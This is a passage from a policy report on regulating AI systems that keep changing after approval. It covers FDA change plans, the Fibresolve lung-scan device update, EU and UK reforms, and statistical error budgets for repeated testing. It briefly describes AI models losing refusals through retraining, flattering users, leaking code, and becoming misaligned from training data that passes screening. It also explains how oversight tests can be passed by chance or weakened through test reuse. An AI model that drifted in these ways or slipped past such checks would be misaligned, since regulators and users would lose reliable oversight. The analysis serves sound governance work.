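The legal consequences of a breach are clear enough, but the maker decides whether one has occurred. FDA inspectors can examine the quality records afterwards, while outsiders have to rely on what the maker and the FDA publish. Carvalho reports that the FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements, along with labelling that describes each change and gives a version history. Public summaries can be thin. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 reported both how often the device detected a condition and how often it correctly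 ruled it out. Without those figures, a hospital has little to compare a later version with.

### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs, before they resort to invasive tests. The FDA authorised it in 2024, with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include IMVARIA staff, describes the first update under that plan.

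Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, the company added a second neural network of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the two networks' results. If the extra information is missing, it uses version 1.

The plan required version 2, like version 1, to identify more than 30% of IPF patients (its sensitivity) and correctly rule out more than 80% of other patients (its specificity). Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning the company had to show with statistical confidence that neither figure had fallen by as much as ten percentage points.

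The company ran both versions on the 300 patients from version 1's original study, none of whom were in the training data. Of these, 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

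Version 2 passed. The two versions gave the same answer for 290 patients, and version 2 was right about eight of the other ten. That difference could be luck, but the plan didn't require an improvement, and the confidence intervals comfortably rule out a ten-point fall. The results were similar for the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for. In that group, sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5% and specificity from 82.5% to 84.5%.

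The size of the test makes a 30% floor on sensitivity stricter than it seems. To show at the usual 5% significance level that its sensitivity exceeds 30%, a version tested on 83 IPF patients has to identify at least 33 of them, or about 40%. Version 1 cleared that by one patient. This strictness is a serious obstacle for local versions. A hospital that could find only 20 IPF patients to test its own version on would need the software to identify ten of them, or 50%, so a version as good as the one on the market would probably fail.

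Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison precise, because any difference in results must come from the software. But the patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show whether version 2 works well on the patients and scanners of 2026. If the company reuses the 300 patients for every update, it may also select versions that happen to suit those patients. Reusing them once does little harm, but hundreds of reuses would make the results hard to trust, even if the company never trained on the test data.

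Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that a new version's overall performance is compared with that of the version the FDA authorised, but that its performance on subgroups of patients is compared with that of the prior version. These baselines are the same for version 2 but differ for version 3, so performance on subgroups could decline slowly across versions, as the coding assistant's refusals did. The overall floors would limit that decline only if the subgroup were large enough to pull down the total.

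Fibresolve also doesn't learn continually. About two years after the original authorisation, its maker prepared one new fixed version, tested it and compared it with the old one. Frequent updates would be difficult in any case, because reference diagnoses take a long time to obtain, whereas a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds. In the study, panels of specialists made the reference diagnoses, and they had surgical tissue for 94.7% of the patients.

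### How many devices have plans?

Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries by hand and found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 devices with plans were in radiology, as were about three-quarters of all 168. Seventeen of the plans came from American manufacturers.

Carvalho gives a much lower figure of 15 AI devices with plans, out of 1,016 authorised up to the end of 2024. Including devices without AI raises the number with plans to 53. The two counts of AI devices can't both be right, since 28 devices in one year can't be part of a total of 15. They probably differ because of their methods. Almarie and colleagues looked for plans in each device's documents, while Carvalho seems to have matched a list of AI devices against a list of plans, though that is a guess. Such a match would miss any device absent from either list. Almarie's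 hand count seems the better guide to 2024, but it would also miss any plan that a summary left out.

Both counts stop less than four weeks after the FDA issued its final guidance, so they provide almost no evidence of its effect. Uptake may have risen a good deal in 2025 and 2026. The counts also don't separate plans that allow a device to keep learning from plans that only allow new fixed versions, so the number that allow continuous learning is unknown and might be zero. Fibresolve is evidence only for the more cautious kind, which allows new fixed versions.

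### Can a maker foresee the changes that matter?

Critics often object that these plans cover only the changes a maker could predict when it applied. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, argue that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes that early. They add that, in American makers' experience, a plan gives only as much freedom as the regulator will accept. They conclude that plans accommodate neither open-ended learning, such as a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new data, nor agents that consult a database other people keep updating, such as the medical index PubMed. An agent's answers can change when the database does, even if the device's maker has done nothing.

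This seems right about open-ended learning, but Fibresolve suggests that a plan can be broader than the criticism implies. The update was large by engineering standards, adding a new type of network and three new inputs. The company had to predict what kind of change it would make, but not the weights of version 2, and the FDA had to agree on how to tell whether the result was acceptable. That was possible because Fibresolve answers one question, and specialists can eventually establish the right answer.

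The difficulty is greater with harms that nobody thought to measure. An update could make a device less accurate for a small group of patients and still pass every test in a protocol that checks only overall accuracy and a few other subgroups. Both versions of Fibresolve identified only 11.8% of the IPF patients whose lung capacity was still good, a weakness the company knows about because it looked at that group separately.

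The strongest argument for plans is that without them, makers have a reason not to update their devices. Carvalho counts 53,315 supplementary applications for 1,678 devices with premarket approval, or about 32 per device. These take makers and reviewers a lot of work, which a maker can avoid by leaving its device unchanged. That isn't safe either, because, as Freyer and colleagues point out, a fixed model gradually becomes less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change. They also report that European makers often sell fixed models because of the cost of reassessment. A plan at least makes it practical to correct a model that is getting worse, and it commits the maker to a test before the maker has a new version to defend.

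### The proposed European reform

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Medical Device Regulation to let a maker submit a PCCP with its original application and later make the listed changes without a new authorisation. Freyer and colleagues, who include academics, a lawyer and a Philips employee, welcome the proposal but consider it only a partial solution. They want official guidance on what evidence and monitoring a plan needs and which software changes outside a plan should lead to a reassessment.

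At the end of August 2026, the proposal was not yet law. A committee of the European Parliament had drafted amendments, and the proposal could still be delayed or rejected. Its relationship to the AI Act is also unsettled. Many medical AI devices will count as high-risk under that Act from August 2028, so a maker that updates a device could face one test for a "significant change" under device law and another for a substantial modification under the AI Act. A plan that satisfied only one of the two laws would be much less useful to the maker. The Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where device law gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the rules for doing so.

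### The British recommendations

The United Kingdom is considering combining advance approval with much closer monitoring. Its medical-device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent commission in September 2025. The commission published its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), a year later.

The commission doubts that regulators can keep relying on checks before release. In a passage quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, it warns that identifying and checking changes at that stage will become harder and less practical as more devices adapt to their surroundings. It still wants the MHRA to provide a clear way to manage and authorise changes in advance. These positions are compatible if advance approval is only part of the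 system, as the commission's other recommendations suggest.

One proposed approach is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the maker would get fuller authorisation once the model had performed well in real use. AI devices would also be monitored continuously while in service. The commission wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers too, which would include fines, according to HTN.

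Under American plans, the FDA judges the maker's tests before anyone knows how the changed device will behave in hospitals. Staged authorisation addresses this weakness, but it wouldn't by itself be enough for a device that keeps learning. If the weights change after the supervised period, the good record belongs to an earlier version. Safety would then depend mainly on continuous monitoring, which is adequate only where hospitals find out fairly soon whether the device was right. For a disease like IPF, finding out may take months.

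The commission had discussed PCCPs in March 2026, after a presentation by an MHRA official. According to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026), members asked what performance data a regulator can see under a plan, and whether a plan could cover a whole category of technology instead of one product. They agreed that they needed to consider how monitoring after release could be part of the plans. The MHRA has also been examining this in its AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies and regulators try out rules on real products. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists change plans and monitoring after release together as one of three problems the scheme examined with seven products.

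On 6 October 2026, the British government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance doesn't change the law, and the response sets out only first steps. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that, on the same day, the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the Airlock, on monitoring AI devices after release and managing them safely throughout their working lives.

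## Can permitted changes be written down in advance for a general-purpose AI system?

A medical change plan works because the maker and the regulator can agree in advance on how to judge each change. They can agree because the device has one intended purpose, a measurable endpoint shows whether it achieves that purpose, a reference dataset lets the maker test every version on the same cases, and a reviewer can refuse a plan that is too loose. Fibresolve met all four conditions, largely because it answers one question about one disease. A general-purpose model meets none of them fully, though it comes close to meeting them for a few specific dangers.

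### What a general-purpose model lacks

Under an American plan, changes must stay within the product's intended purpose. The coding assistant's purpose, helping programmers, rules out very little. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes the same problem with much narrower products. In February 2026, regulators, clinicians and companies tried out change plans on three medical tools, one of which uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. The delegates, whose views are not MHRA policy, worried that broad wording could hide real changes. For example, if a tool is for "all patients", it is unclear whether extending it to a new group changes its purpose.

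A general-purpose system's use can also change while the system stays the same. In one example from Schnurr's paper for CERRE, a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and the human resources staff start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. The assistant may now be supporting a high-risk use, although nobody has modified it or decided to deploy it for recruitment. A plan that lists changes to the model would not cover this new use.

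According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), the FDA and a developer agree on a clinical trial's endpoints, the results it will measure, before the trial starts. Testers can count how often the coding assistant refuses harmful requests or writes insecure code, but no single figure measures whether it is safe. Its answers may also vary when the input stays the same, so testers cannot simply check that old inputs still produce the old outputs. For the note summariser, the MHRA delegates suggested measuring invented facts, missing clinical information and misplaced emphasis. They saw some value in having a second model grade the summaries, but warned that it might have the same blind spots as the first.

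Reference datasets are also a difficulty. The FDA wants test data to represent the people a device is for, to be independent of the training data, and generally to come from different sites. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything programmers might ask for. Independence is also hard to maintain when a system learns from its users, since a programmer who pastes a published test question into the coding assistant may be adding it to the next round of training. A fixed dataset can also become outdated. The workshop discussed Eye2Gene, which reads retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases and may cover more genes over time. An unchanged test set would then represent its work less accurately, but a new one would change the baseline for judging later versions.

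As Schnurr notes, general-purpose systems also usually lack the assessed baseline on which the EU's test for a substantial modification depends. A legislature could partly fix this by requiring a full test of one snapshot and a comparison of later versions with the results. But without an intended purpose, it would still be unclear which differences mattered.

The lack of a reviewer is in principle the easiest gap to fill, because a legislature can give an agency the power to refuse. But the agency would also need grounds for refusing, and in medicine those grounds come from the other three conditions.

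### Lists of changes and outcome limits

A drafter can write an envelope as a list of permitted kinds of change, or as outcome limits that every later version must meet. Medical plans combine the two. The example clauses below, invented for the coding assistant, keep them separate so that the weaknesses of each are easier to see.

> **Illustration 1: a list of permitted changes.** The company may make these changes without a new assessment: (a) retraining the assistant's existing model on users' acceptance, rejection or correction of its code; (b) rewording its standing instructions; (c) updating its reference documents on programming languages. The company must obtain a new assessment before making any other change, including replacing the underlying model, adding a tool, or letting the assistant run commands without the user's approval.

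> **Illustration 2: outcome limits.** The company may offer users a new version, however it produced that version, only if the version first meets both limits in the regulator's test: (a) it refuses at least 97% of clearly harmful requests, and (b) it introduces a serious security flaw in no more than 2% of coding tasks.

The list resembles how the MHRA delegates sorted changes to the note summariser. They thought refined prompts and small workflow adjustments could probably fit within a plan if the maker documented them and performance stayed within set bounds. They also thought that giving the model additional trusted documents would probably need a structured evaluation, and that moving to a different version of the underlying model would mostly fall outside the plan.

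Illustration 1 permits all 1,460 of the coding assistant's yearly updates, because each is retraining on user feedback. An inspector could check this from the training records without testing any version. But the clause also permits the gradual decline in refusals described earlier, because each step in that decline is a permitted kind of change.

The same kind of change can also produce very different results. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained nine language models to detect invented answers, using four amounts of training data and repeating each of the 36 combinations 59 times. In one combination, where the runs differed only in their random seed, most runs scored about 0.97 out of 1, but about one in five fell below the required level and several did little better than guessing. A failed detector may flag nothing, which looks the same as finding nothing wrong.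 The coding assistant's updates start from a working version, so they are probably less likely to fail this badly. Still, a clause that permits "retraining" would permit the failed runs as well as the good ones.

Illustration 2 catches the decline in refusals as soon as the rate falls below 97%, whatever caused it. It also lets the company replace the model or try a new training method if the results are good enough. But the company must run a test before every release, and it has six hours for each. If measuring security flaws took the full 21 days, a company testing one version at a time could release only 17 versions a year.

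Frequent testing also creates a statistical problem. Suppose the regulator tests each version on 2,000 fresh requests. A version that really refuses 96.5% of such requests would still score 97% or more about one time in eight, by luck. A company submitting four such versions a day would have roughly a 40% chance of getting at least one through on the first day. The drafter could instead require the company to show at the usual 5% significance level that the true rate is above 97%, which would take 1,953 refusals out of 2,000. But then a version that really refuses 98%, making it as good as the one that passed the original tests, would fail about one time in eight.

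### How wide should the envelope be?

If the envelope is narrow, the company must often return for reassessment. Suppose the drafter restricts Illustration 1 to retraining on corrections to code in one programming language, and one update in a hundred falls outside the envelope. If the company must stop updating during each new assessment, it will update for 25 days on average and then wait 21 days. The wait also delays repairs, such as a fix for a newly discovered security flaw.

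A plan that describes permitted changes broadly allows almost anything. "Retraining on user feedback to make the assistant more useful" would cover all ordinary updates, but also the loss of refusals that Barez describes. For medical devices, the regulator decides how broad a plan can be when it accepts or rejects it, which stops makers from writing plans that permit everything.

As Schnurr observes, the EU's AI Act lets the provider decide how wide a range of changes to permit in advance. That choice also affects the provider's customers, because a customer who makes a change that counts as substantial and wasn't foreseen in the assessment takes on the provider's duties for the changed system, including the new assessment.

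The Act gives little guidance on this choice. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, complain that it doesn't specify how detailed a description of predetermined changes must be. They would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the provider's technical documentation, until official standards settle the matter. This cautious reading seems too narrow, because Article 43(4) expressly exempts predetermined changes to a system's *performance*. Under their reading, the exemption would cover little that matters to a patient.

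Khan and Saeed's worked example shows how demanding this reading would be. A company uses another developer's foundation model to build a tool that helps decide how urgently patients need care. That developer retrains the model, and the tool starts ranking patients differently even though its maker has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed would require a new assessment and have the tool go back to the last validated version in the meantime. If the model changed every six hours, as the coding assistant's does, the maker could never finish assessing one version before the next replaced it. It would have to insist on a frozen copy or stop selling the tool.

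As Schnurr describes it, the European Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, bases the assessment of a software update on whether it opens new ways to attack the product, or changes the likelihood or impact of risks the maker has already identified. These questions are more general than a long list of technical changes, but more specific than a permission to improve the product. They suit updates whose engineers know what they altered, but after retraining, the company would have to test the assistant before it could answer them.

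Outcome limits ease the dilemma when a danger is well understood and quick to test. The company can train the assistant largely as it chooses, because the limit applies to the result. For dangers that take weeks to examine, the drafter still has to choose between making the company hold back updates and letting it release them without the evidence.

### When an approved update makes other systems worse

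Even a well-drawn envelope covers only the product it belongs to. Schnurr's hospital example, in its full form, has four AI systems from different companies, each with its own conformity assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
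- System C watches for deterioration on the ward, with tighter alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients.
- System D helps staff allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

The maker of system A retrains it on data from a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update stays within A's change plan, but the makers of systems B and C tested their systems on A's old scores.

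A more accurate score could put a patient in more danger. Suppose the old version of A overestimated an 80-year-old patient's risk at 8%, and the new version correctly puts it at 5%. Suppose also that C treats anyone above 6% as high-risk, a cut-off its maker may have chosen because it worked well with A's old, inflated scores. The patient now gets looser alarm thresholds, so the ward notices the patient's deterioration later, and D may suggest an earlier discharge because C reports no problem.

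An outcome limit on A wouldn't prevent this, since A has improved. A plan for C probably wouldn't either. The MHRA delegates thought that a plan should govern changes to the product itself, and that effects from outside should be handled through monitoring after release or local arrangements. Someone would have to test the four systems together. The hospital is the only party that can see the whole chain, but it may lack the expertise and access to run the tests.

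Schnurr notes that the AI Act largely doesn't address how companies in a supply chain should tell one another about modifications. A drafter could at least require A's maker to warn known users of its scores before an update, and to supply old and new scores side by side for a trial period. This seems manageable for a hospital with four systems, but a general-purpose model may have thousands of other products built on it, and its developer often can't see how they use its output. If the coding assistant's company had to give each of those products a week's trial of every update, 28 trials would be running at any time.

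### What outcome limits miss

An outcome limit protects only what its test measures. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates 12 months of a model predicting patients' risk while the frequency of the condition gradually changes. The model's ability to rank patients by risk stays at about 0.83 on a standard scale. But the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the true ones grows from 0.02 to 0.12, and a measure of average harm in the worst 5% of cases rises from 0.08 to 0.28. If the only requirement were a minimum ranking ability, the model would pass all year, but limits on the other two measures would catch the problem by month six. Because the data are simulated, the example shows only that such a failure is possible. The FDA can set performance requirements for changes under a plan, but Chakraborty points out that its guidance does not specify how makers should measure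 safety over time.

A general-purpose model can cause many more kinds of harm, and nobody can list them all in advance. Illustration 2 would miss a version that had started to flatter its users or leak one customer's code to another. Adding tests for both would still miss harms that nobody had thought of.

One reply is that a partial limit still catches known dangers, including some of the worst. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) provides some evidence for this from a simulation of a lender's compliance checks on customers. The simulated system flags customers for links to sanctions lists, bad publicity or political office, taking into account how much of a company they own. A regulator then reinterprets the rule so that fewer customers should be flagged, and software proposes changes to the system until it fits the new rule.

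Each proposed change had to pass a test on past cases, relabelled under the new rule. It had to reduce errors by a statistically significant amount and turn no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. Of 7,449 proposals, 144 passed, and none of these increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov then replaced the test with a simpler check, which accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work. Of the 550 changes that passed this check, 309 were harmful. In 49 of 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged.

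The simpler check failed because people reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of those the system cleared. A system that stopped flagging people therefore seemed to be improving. The coding assistant's feedback has a similar gap, since users rarely report harmful answers they asked for. Setting a minimum level of refusals would correct for this.

Akhtyamov acknowledges limits to the result. The simulation didn't include a language model. The separate cases came from the same data and followed the same rule as the test cases, so the absence of harmful admissions was expected, and the contrast with the simpler check is more informative. The test didn't measure bias between groups of people, so it couldn't have stopped a change that made bias worse. It was also sometimes too strict. In the hardest setting, it rejected the exactly correct repair 24 times, and only half the runs recovered.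 Doubling the tolerance to 1% let all ten recover without admitting a harmful change.

### Has anyone proposed a change plan for frontier models?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full change plan for a frontier model. The broader idea of an "FDA for AI" is older and was popular in 2023, when 43 submissions to a US government consultation on AI accountability mentioned the FDA. That year, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts about applying the agency's methods to foundation models. Its paper focuses on audits and approval gates, where a developer must satisfy a regulator before going further. A change plan would specify what the developer may do after passing a gate.

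Akhtyamov's design, which no regulator has reviewed, is the closest thing to a change plan for systems built on language models. In the technical documentation required by Article 43(4), the provider would specify the edits that the software may make, a library of approved components, and the test for admitting a change. Every change would also be recorded before it took effect. The plan combines a list of what is permitted with limits on outcomes, as medical plans do.

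The design keeps the model's weights fixed and lets only the instructions, tool use and arrangement of components change. Akhtyamov fixes the weights because a reviewer can read and reverse an edit to an instruction, whereas an update to the weights can't be separated into changes that anyone can name. As a result, the system can't learn anything that instructions and components can't express. The design would forbid all of the coding assistant's six-hourly updates.

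A business that rents its model would also need the supplier to keep the weights fixed. Akhtyamov concedes that the design gives no protection if the supplier changes the model. A lender that built its compliance checks on the coding assistant's model could follow its own plan while the weights changed four times a day.

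## Can a regulator license the way a system learns?

A regulator could approve the learning procedure instead of listing permitted changes or setting limits on results. The company would submit its procedure for turning users' feedback into updates, specifying how it selects data, how it trains, and which tests a new version must pass. The regulator would examine the procedure once, and every resulting version would be lawful as long as the company followed it. An FDA change plan also contains a method, in its modification protocol, but that method is for carrying out a list of changes that a reviewer has already seen, and a procedure licence would have no such list.

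If a regulator licensed the way a system learns, its work wouldn't grow with the number of updates. One approval could cover all 1,460 versions of the coding assistant in a year. The regulator could also look for faults that a test of one version may not reveal, such as a reward that favours giving in to users.

The weakness of licensing a training procedure is that a good procedure can still produce a bad version. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, distinguish a certificate for a finished model from one for a training procedure. The first covers the model's score on new test questions, and the second covers the average score over many training runs. A single run can fall well below that average. Suppose that 99 in 100 of the coding assistant's updates raise its refusal rate by 0.02 percentage points and the other lowers it by one percentage point. The average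 effect is positive, so the procedure would qualify for its certificate, but it would still produce about 15 bad updates a year.

A procedure certificate also assumes that the training data and scoring rules stay fixed from run to run. The coding assistant's data come from users reacting to its previous versions, so they keep changing. A regulator therefore can't safely accept whatever a licensed procedure produces. The procedure has to include a test that each version passes before release, and much of the licence's value depends on how well that test works over thousands of updates.

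### Licensing the company: the Pre-Cert pilot

A licence for a procedure is narrower than a licence for a company. With a company licence, the regulator would have approved the company's staff and working habits, so the company could rewrite its training code freely. Under a procedure licence, it would need a new approval to rewrite the code, however good its reputation.

The FDA explored company licensing from 2017 to 2022 in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. Under this approach, the agency would appraise how well a maker of medical software develops and monitors its products, then review the products of good makers more quickly. FDA staff tried this on mock applications and compared the results with ordinary reviews, while every real device still went through the usual process.

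Legal limits constrained almost every part of the pilot, according to its final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). Federal agencies need special approval to collect the same information from ten or more parties, so the FDA enrolled only nine companies. It could formally apply the new approach only to De Novo requests, which left few devices to study. Citeline's *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion piece, says the FDA tied the pilot to that route after three senators complained in 2018 that the agency was exceeding its powers. Under De Novo, any special conditions the FDA set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies it had never appraised. The FDA also couldn't make participants provide more information than existing law required. It concluded that the approach was impractical under its current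 powers and that a new one would need legislation.

An agency that wanted to license learning procedures would probably face the same obstacles unless its statute let it demand training code, data rules and test results. Broader powers would not have solved all of the FDA's problems, though. The FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that it learned more from measurements of how well a company's processes worked over time than from the written procedures alone. The second finding counts against any licence based mainly on a written description of how a system learns.

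### How a system gets worse although every update passes

Two kinds of error build up over many updates. One is that an unacceptable version passes its test by chance. Suppose that every candidate version is unacceptable, and that each independently has a probability *a* of passing anyway. The chance that at least one of *n* candidates passes is 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *a* is the usual 5%, there is a 98.7% chance that at least one of the coding assistant's 84 updates during a full safety test wrongly passes. This is a worst case, since most candidates are presumably fine.

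The other error comes from the tolerance a sensible test allows. If each update may lose 0.1 percentage points against its predecessor, 84 updates may together lose 8.4 points without failing a test. If the company must instead compare each version with the original snapshot, the total permitted loss stays at 0.1 points however many updates it makes.

Statisticians call this gradual loss "bio-creep" in drug trials, where each new drug has only to be "not much worse" than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether it would also affect medical software that updates under automatic approval. In their simulations, a maker keeps proposing new versions of a program that decides whether a patient has a condition. A version is acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity are each no more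 than five points below those of the version it is compared with, and at least one is higher.

They tested six approval policies, running each simulation 50 times. In one simulation, the proposed updates slowly get worse. Each update lowers one performance measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25. The measure that falls alternates, so every two updates lower both by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the updates first improve and then alternately decline and recover. In a third, the maker retrains the program on a growing pool of patient data, so the updates mostly improve.

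| Policy | What a new version must beat or match | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | Every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
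| BABR | The same, but proven improvements enlarge the budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

The Reset policy shows bio-creep clearly. It approved about nine updates in the slow-decline simulation, and the program lost about seven points on both measures. The Baseline policy prevented that decline, which supports comparing each version with the original snapshot. But a fixed baseline protects only a minimum level of performance and not later gains, so the policy did badly when performance went up and down. Once the program had improved well beyond its first version, almost any later version could beat it, and the policy approved about 42 updates and lost much of the improvement.

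The last column shows the downside of caution. With growing data, approving every update worked best because the proposals were mostly good. The stricter policies approved good updates later, although all the updated programs ended up at about 95%. Never updating was by far the worst choice. A regulator usually won't know which kind of maker it is dealing with, so it can't choose its policy to suit the maker.

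### Error budgets

An error budget limits the chance of a mistake over a whole run of tests instead of in each test separately. The simplest kind divides that chance equally among the tests. To keep the chance of releasing any unacceptable version below 5% over 84 updates, each test can have at most a 0.05 ÷ 84, or about 0.06%, chance of passing an unacceptable version.

The lower level requires a larger test. The coding assistant's refusal test needed 2,000 requests at the 5% level and would need about 4,900 to be as reliable at the 0.06% level. That seems feasible for a test that software can run and mark.

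An equal split works only if someone knows in advance how many updates there will be. For a run with no fixed end, Wu and colleagues suggest giving the *k*th test a share of δ ÷ [*k*(*k* + 1)], where δ is the total budget. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the 84th only 0.0007%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, but each test is harder to pass than the last. In one of their calculations, a modest real improvement had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level and less than a 5% chance at the tenth test's level. They also prove that if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, a procedure of this kind will approve only a finite number of updates, however long it runs.

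An error budget doesn't always justify the extra testing it requires. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which a program repeatedly adjusted its own settings. With only a quick check on each change, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. With an error budget, none did, but testing took about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level also produced no errors and took slightly fewer comparisons than the budget. The budget protects against a long series of doubtful changes, which the simulations evidently didn't contain. It also limits how often the system accepts a bad change, but not how much damage one bad change does.

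Other designs, such as the BAC policy of Feng and colleagues, restore the company's error budget after a set number of steps. They used 15 steps and allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals within them. Fifteen steps take more than a year for a device updated monthly, but less than four days for the coding assistant. The same rule would therefore allow the coding assistant about 19 bad approvals a year. A drafter who borrows an error budget from medicine should state it per year as well as per update.

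A budget can also limit the *share* of accepted updates that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested this on agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools while the model's weights stay fixed. When an agent kept every change that scored higher on a test set, 45.59% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. With an error budget, the share fell to 2.78%, and the agents' final scores were higher than under older statistical methods. If the coding assistant accepted all its updates and 2.78% of them were bad, about 41 a year would still make it no better or make it worse. Most would probably do little harm, because the largest drop in performance during the budgeted runs averaged only 0.047 points.

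### Why reusing a test weakens the budget

These calculations assume that every test uses new requests. At 4,900 requests per version, testing the coding assistant would require about 410,000 new ones every 21 days, so the company will want to reuse old ones.

Reusing test questions is risky because each result gives the developer some information about them. If one version fails and the next passes, the change between them may have helped only with those particular questions. This can happen without the developer intending it, because keeping whichever versions pass favours those that happen to suit the test. The real error rate can then be far higher than the stated one.

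*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), four of whose six authors worked at the FDA, examines how to reuse a test safely. In its method, the tester reveals only whether each version passed, which limits the number of ways the developer can react. There are two possible histories after one test and four after two, and over *n* tests the developer might submit any of 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 different versions. If the tester divides the error budget among all of them, the guarantee holds whichever path the developer takes.

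For 84 updates that means dividing 5% by about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the number of questions a test needs grows slowly as the level gets stricter. For the coding assistant's refusal test, roughly 36,000 requests would be enough, and the tester could use the same set for all 84 versions. That is less than a tenth of the 410,000 that fresh testing would take, although each version would have to answer all 36,000.

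In medicine, 36,000 test cases are usually out of reach, because each one may require a specialist's diagnosis. Feng and colleagues therefore developed corrections that need fewer cases. One requires the developer to describe in advance a hypothetical procedure for updating the model. The more closely the real updates resemble those the procedure would have produced, the more good updates the test can approve. This supports licensing a learning procedure, since a company that has committed to one has already supplied the description.

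The guarantee depends on secrecy. It fails if the company sees which questions a version got wrong, or if the questions enter users' sessions and then the training data. Gao and colleagues instead raise the pass mark for questions that the agent has faced before. Their guarantee holds only if the increase is large enough to offset whatever the agent learned from earlier tests, and the developer has to choose the size of that increase.

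An error budget also assumes that the people using the system stay much the same. In the last simulation by Feng and colleagues, every proposed version was worse than the current one on average, but conditions kept changing, so bad versions sometimes looked better. The BAC policy approved some of them, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for a program that never changed. The coding assistant's users will change, partly in response to the assistant.

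Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed an approval policy that becomes more or less cautious depending on how earlier approvals turned out. It can also have the model decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If conditions change only gradually, the average harm stays below that penalty plus a small margin. However, the policy requires the correct answer for every case it monitors. For harmful requests, the coding assistant's company would have to pay reviewers to supply those answers, since its users won't.

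### Can a licensed procedure screen its own training data?

A licensed procedure could filter the feedback before training, for example by removing sessions in which someone asked for malicious code. This is worth doing, but it can't replace testing the finished version. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

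A filter checks examples one at a time, but a model may learn something harmful from thousands of them together. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), cites earlier experiments in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that showed no visible sign of it. Removing examples can also cause problems, as Cursor found when it discarded Composer's broken commands.

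The problem is worse if the assistant, or a model trained on its output, does the filtering. Gong and colleagues warn that developers may reinforce an evaluator's blind spots when they revise it using outputs it selected. A version that had become too tolerant of insecure code might let more of it into the next version's training data. A licence should at least require the company to keep the filter fixed and separate from the model being trained on the filtered data.

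### Systems that change how they learn

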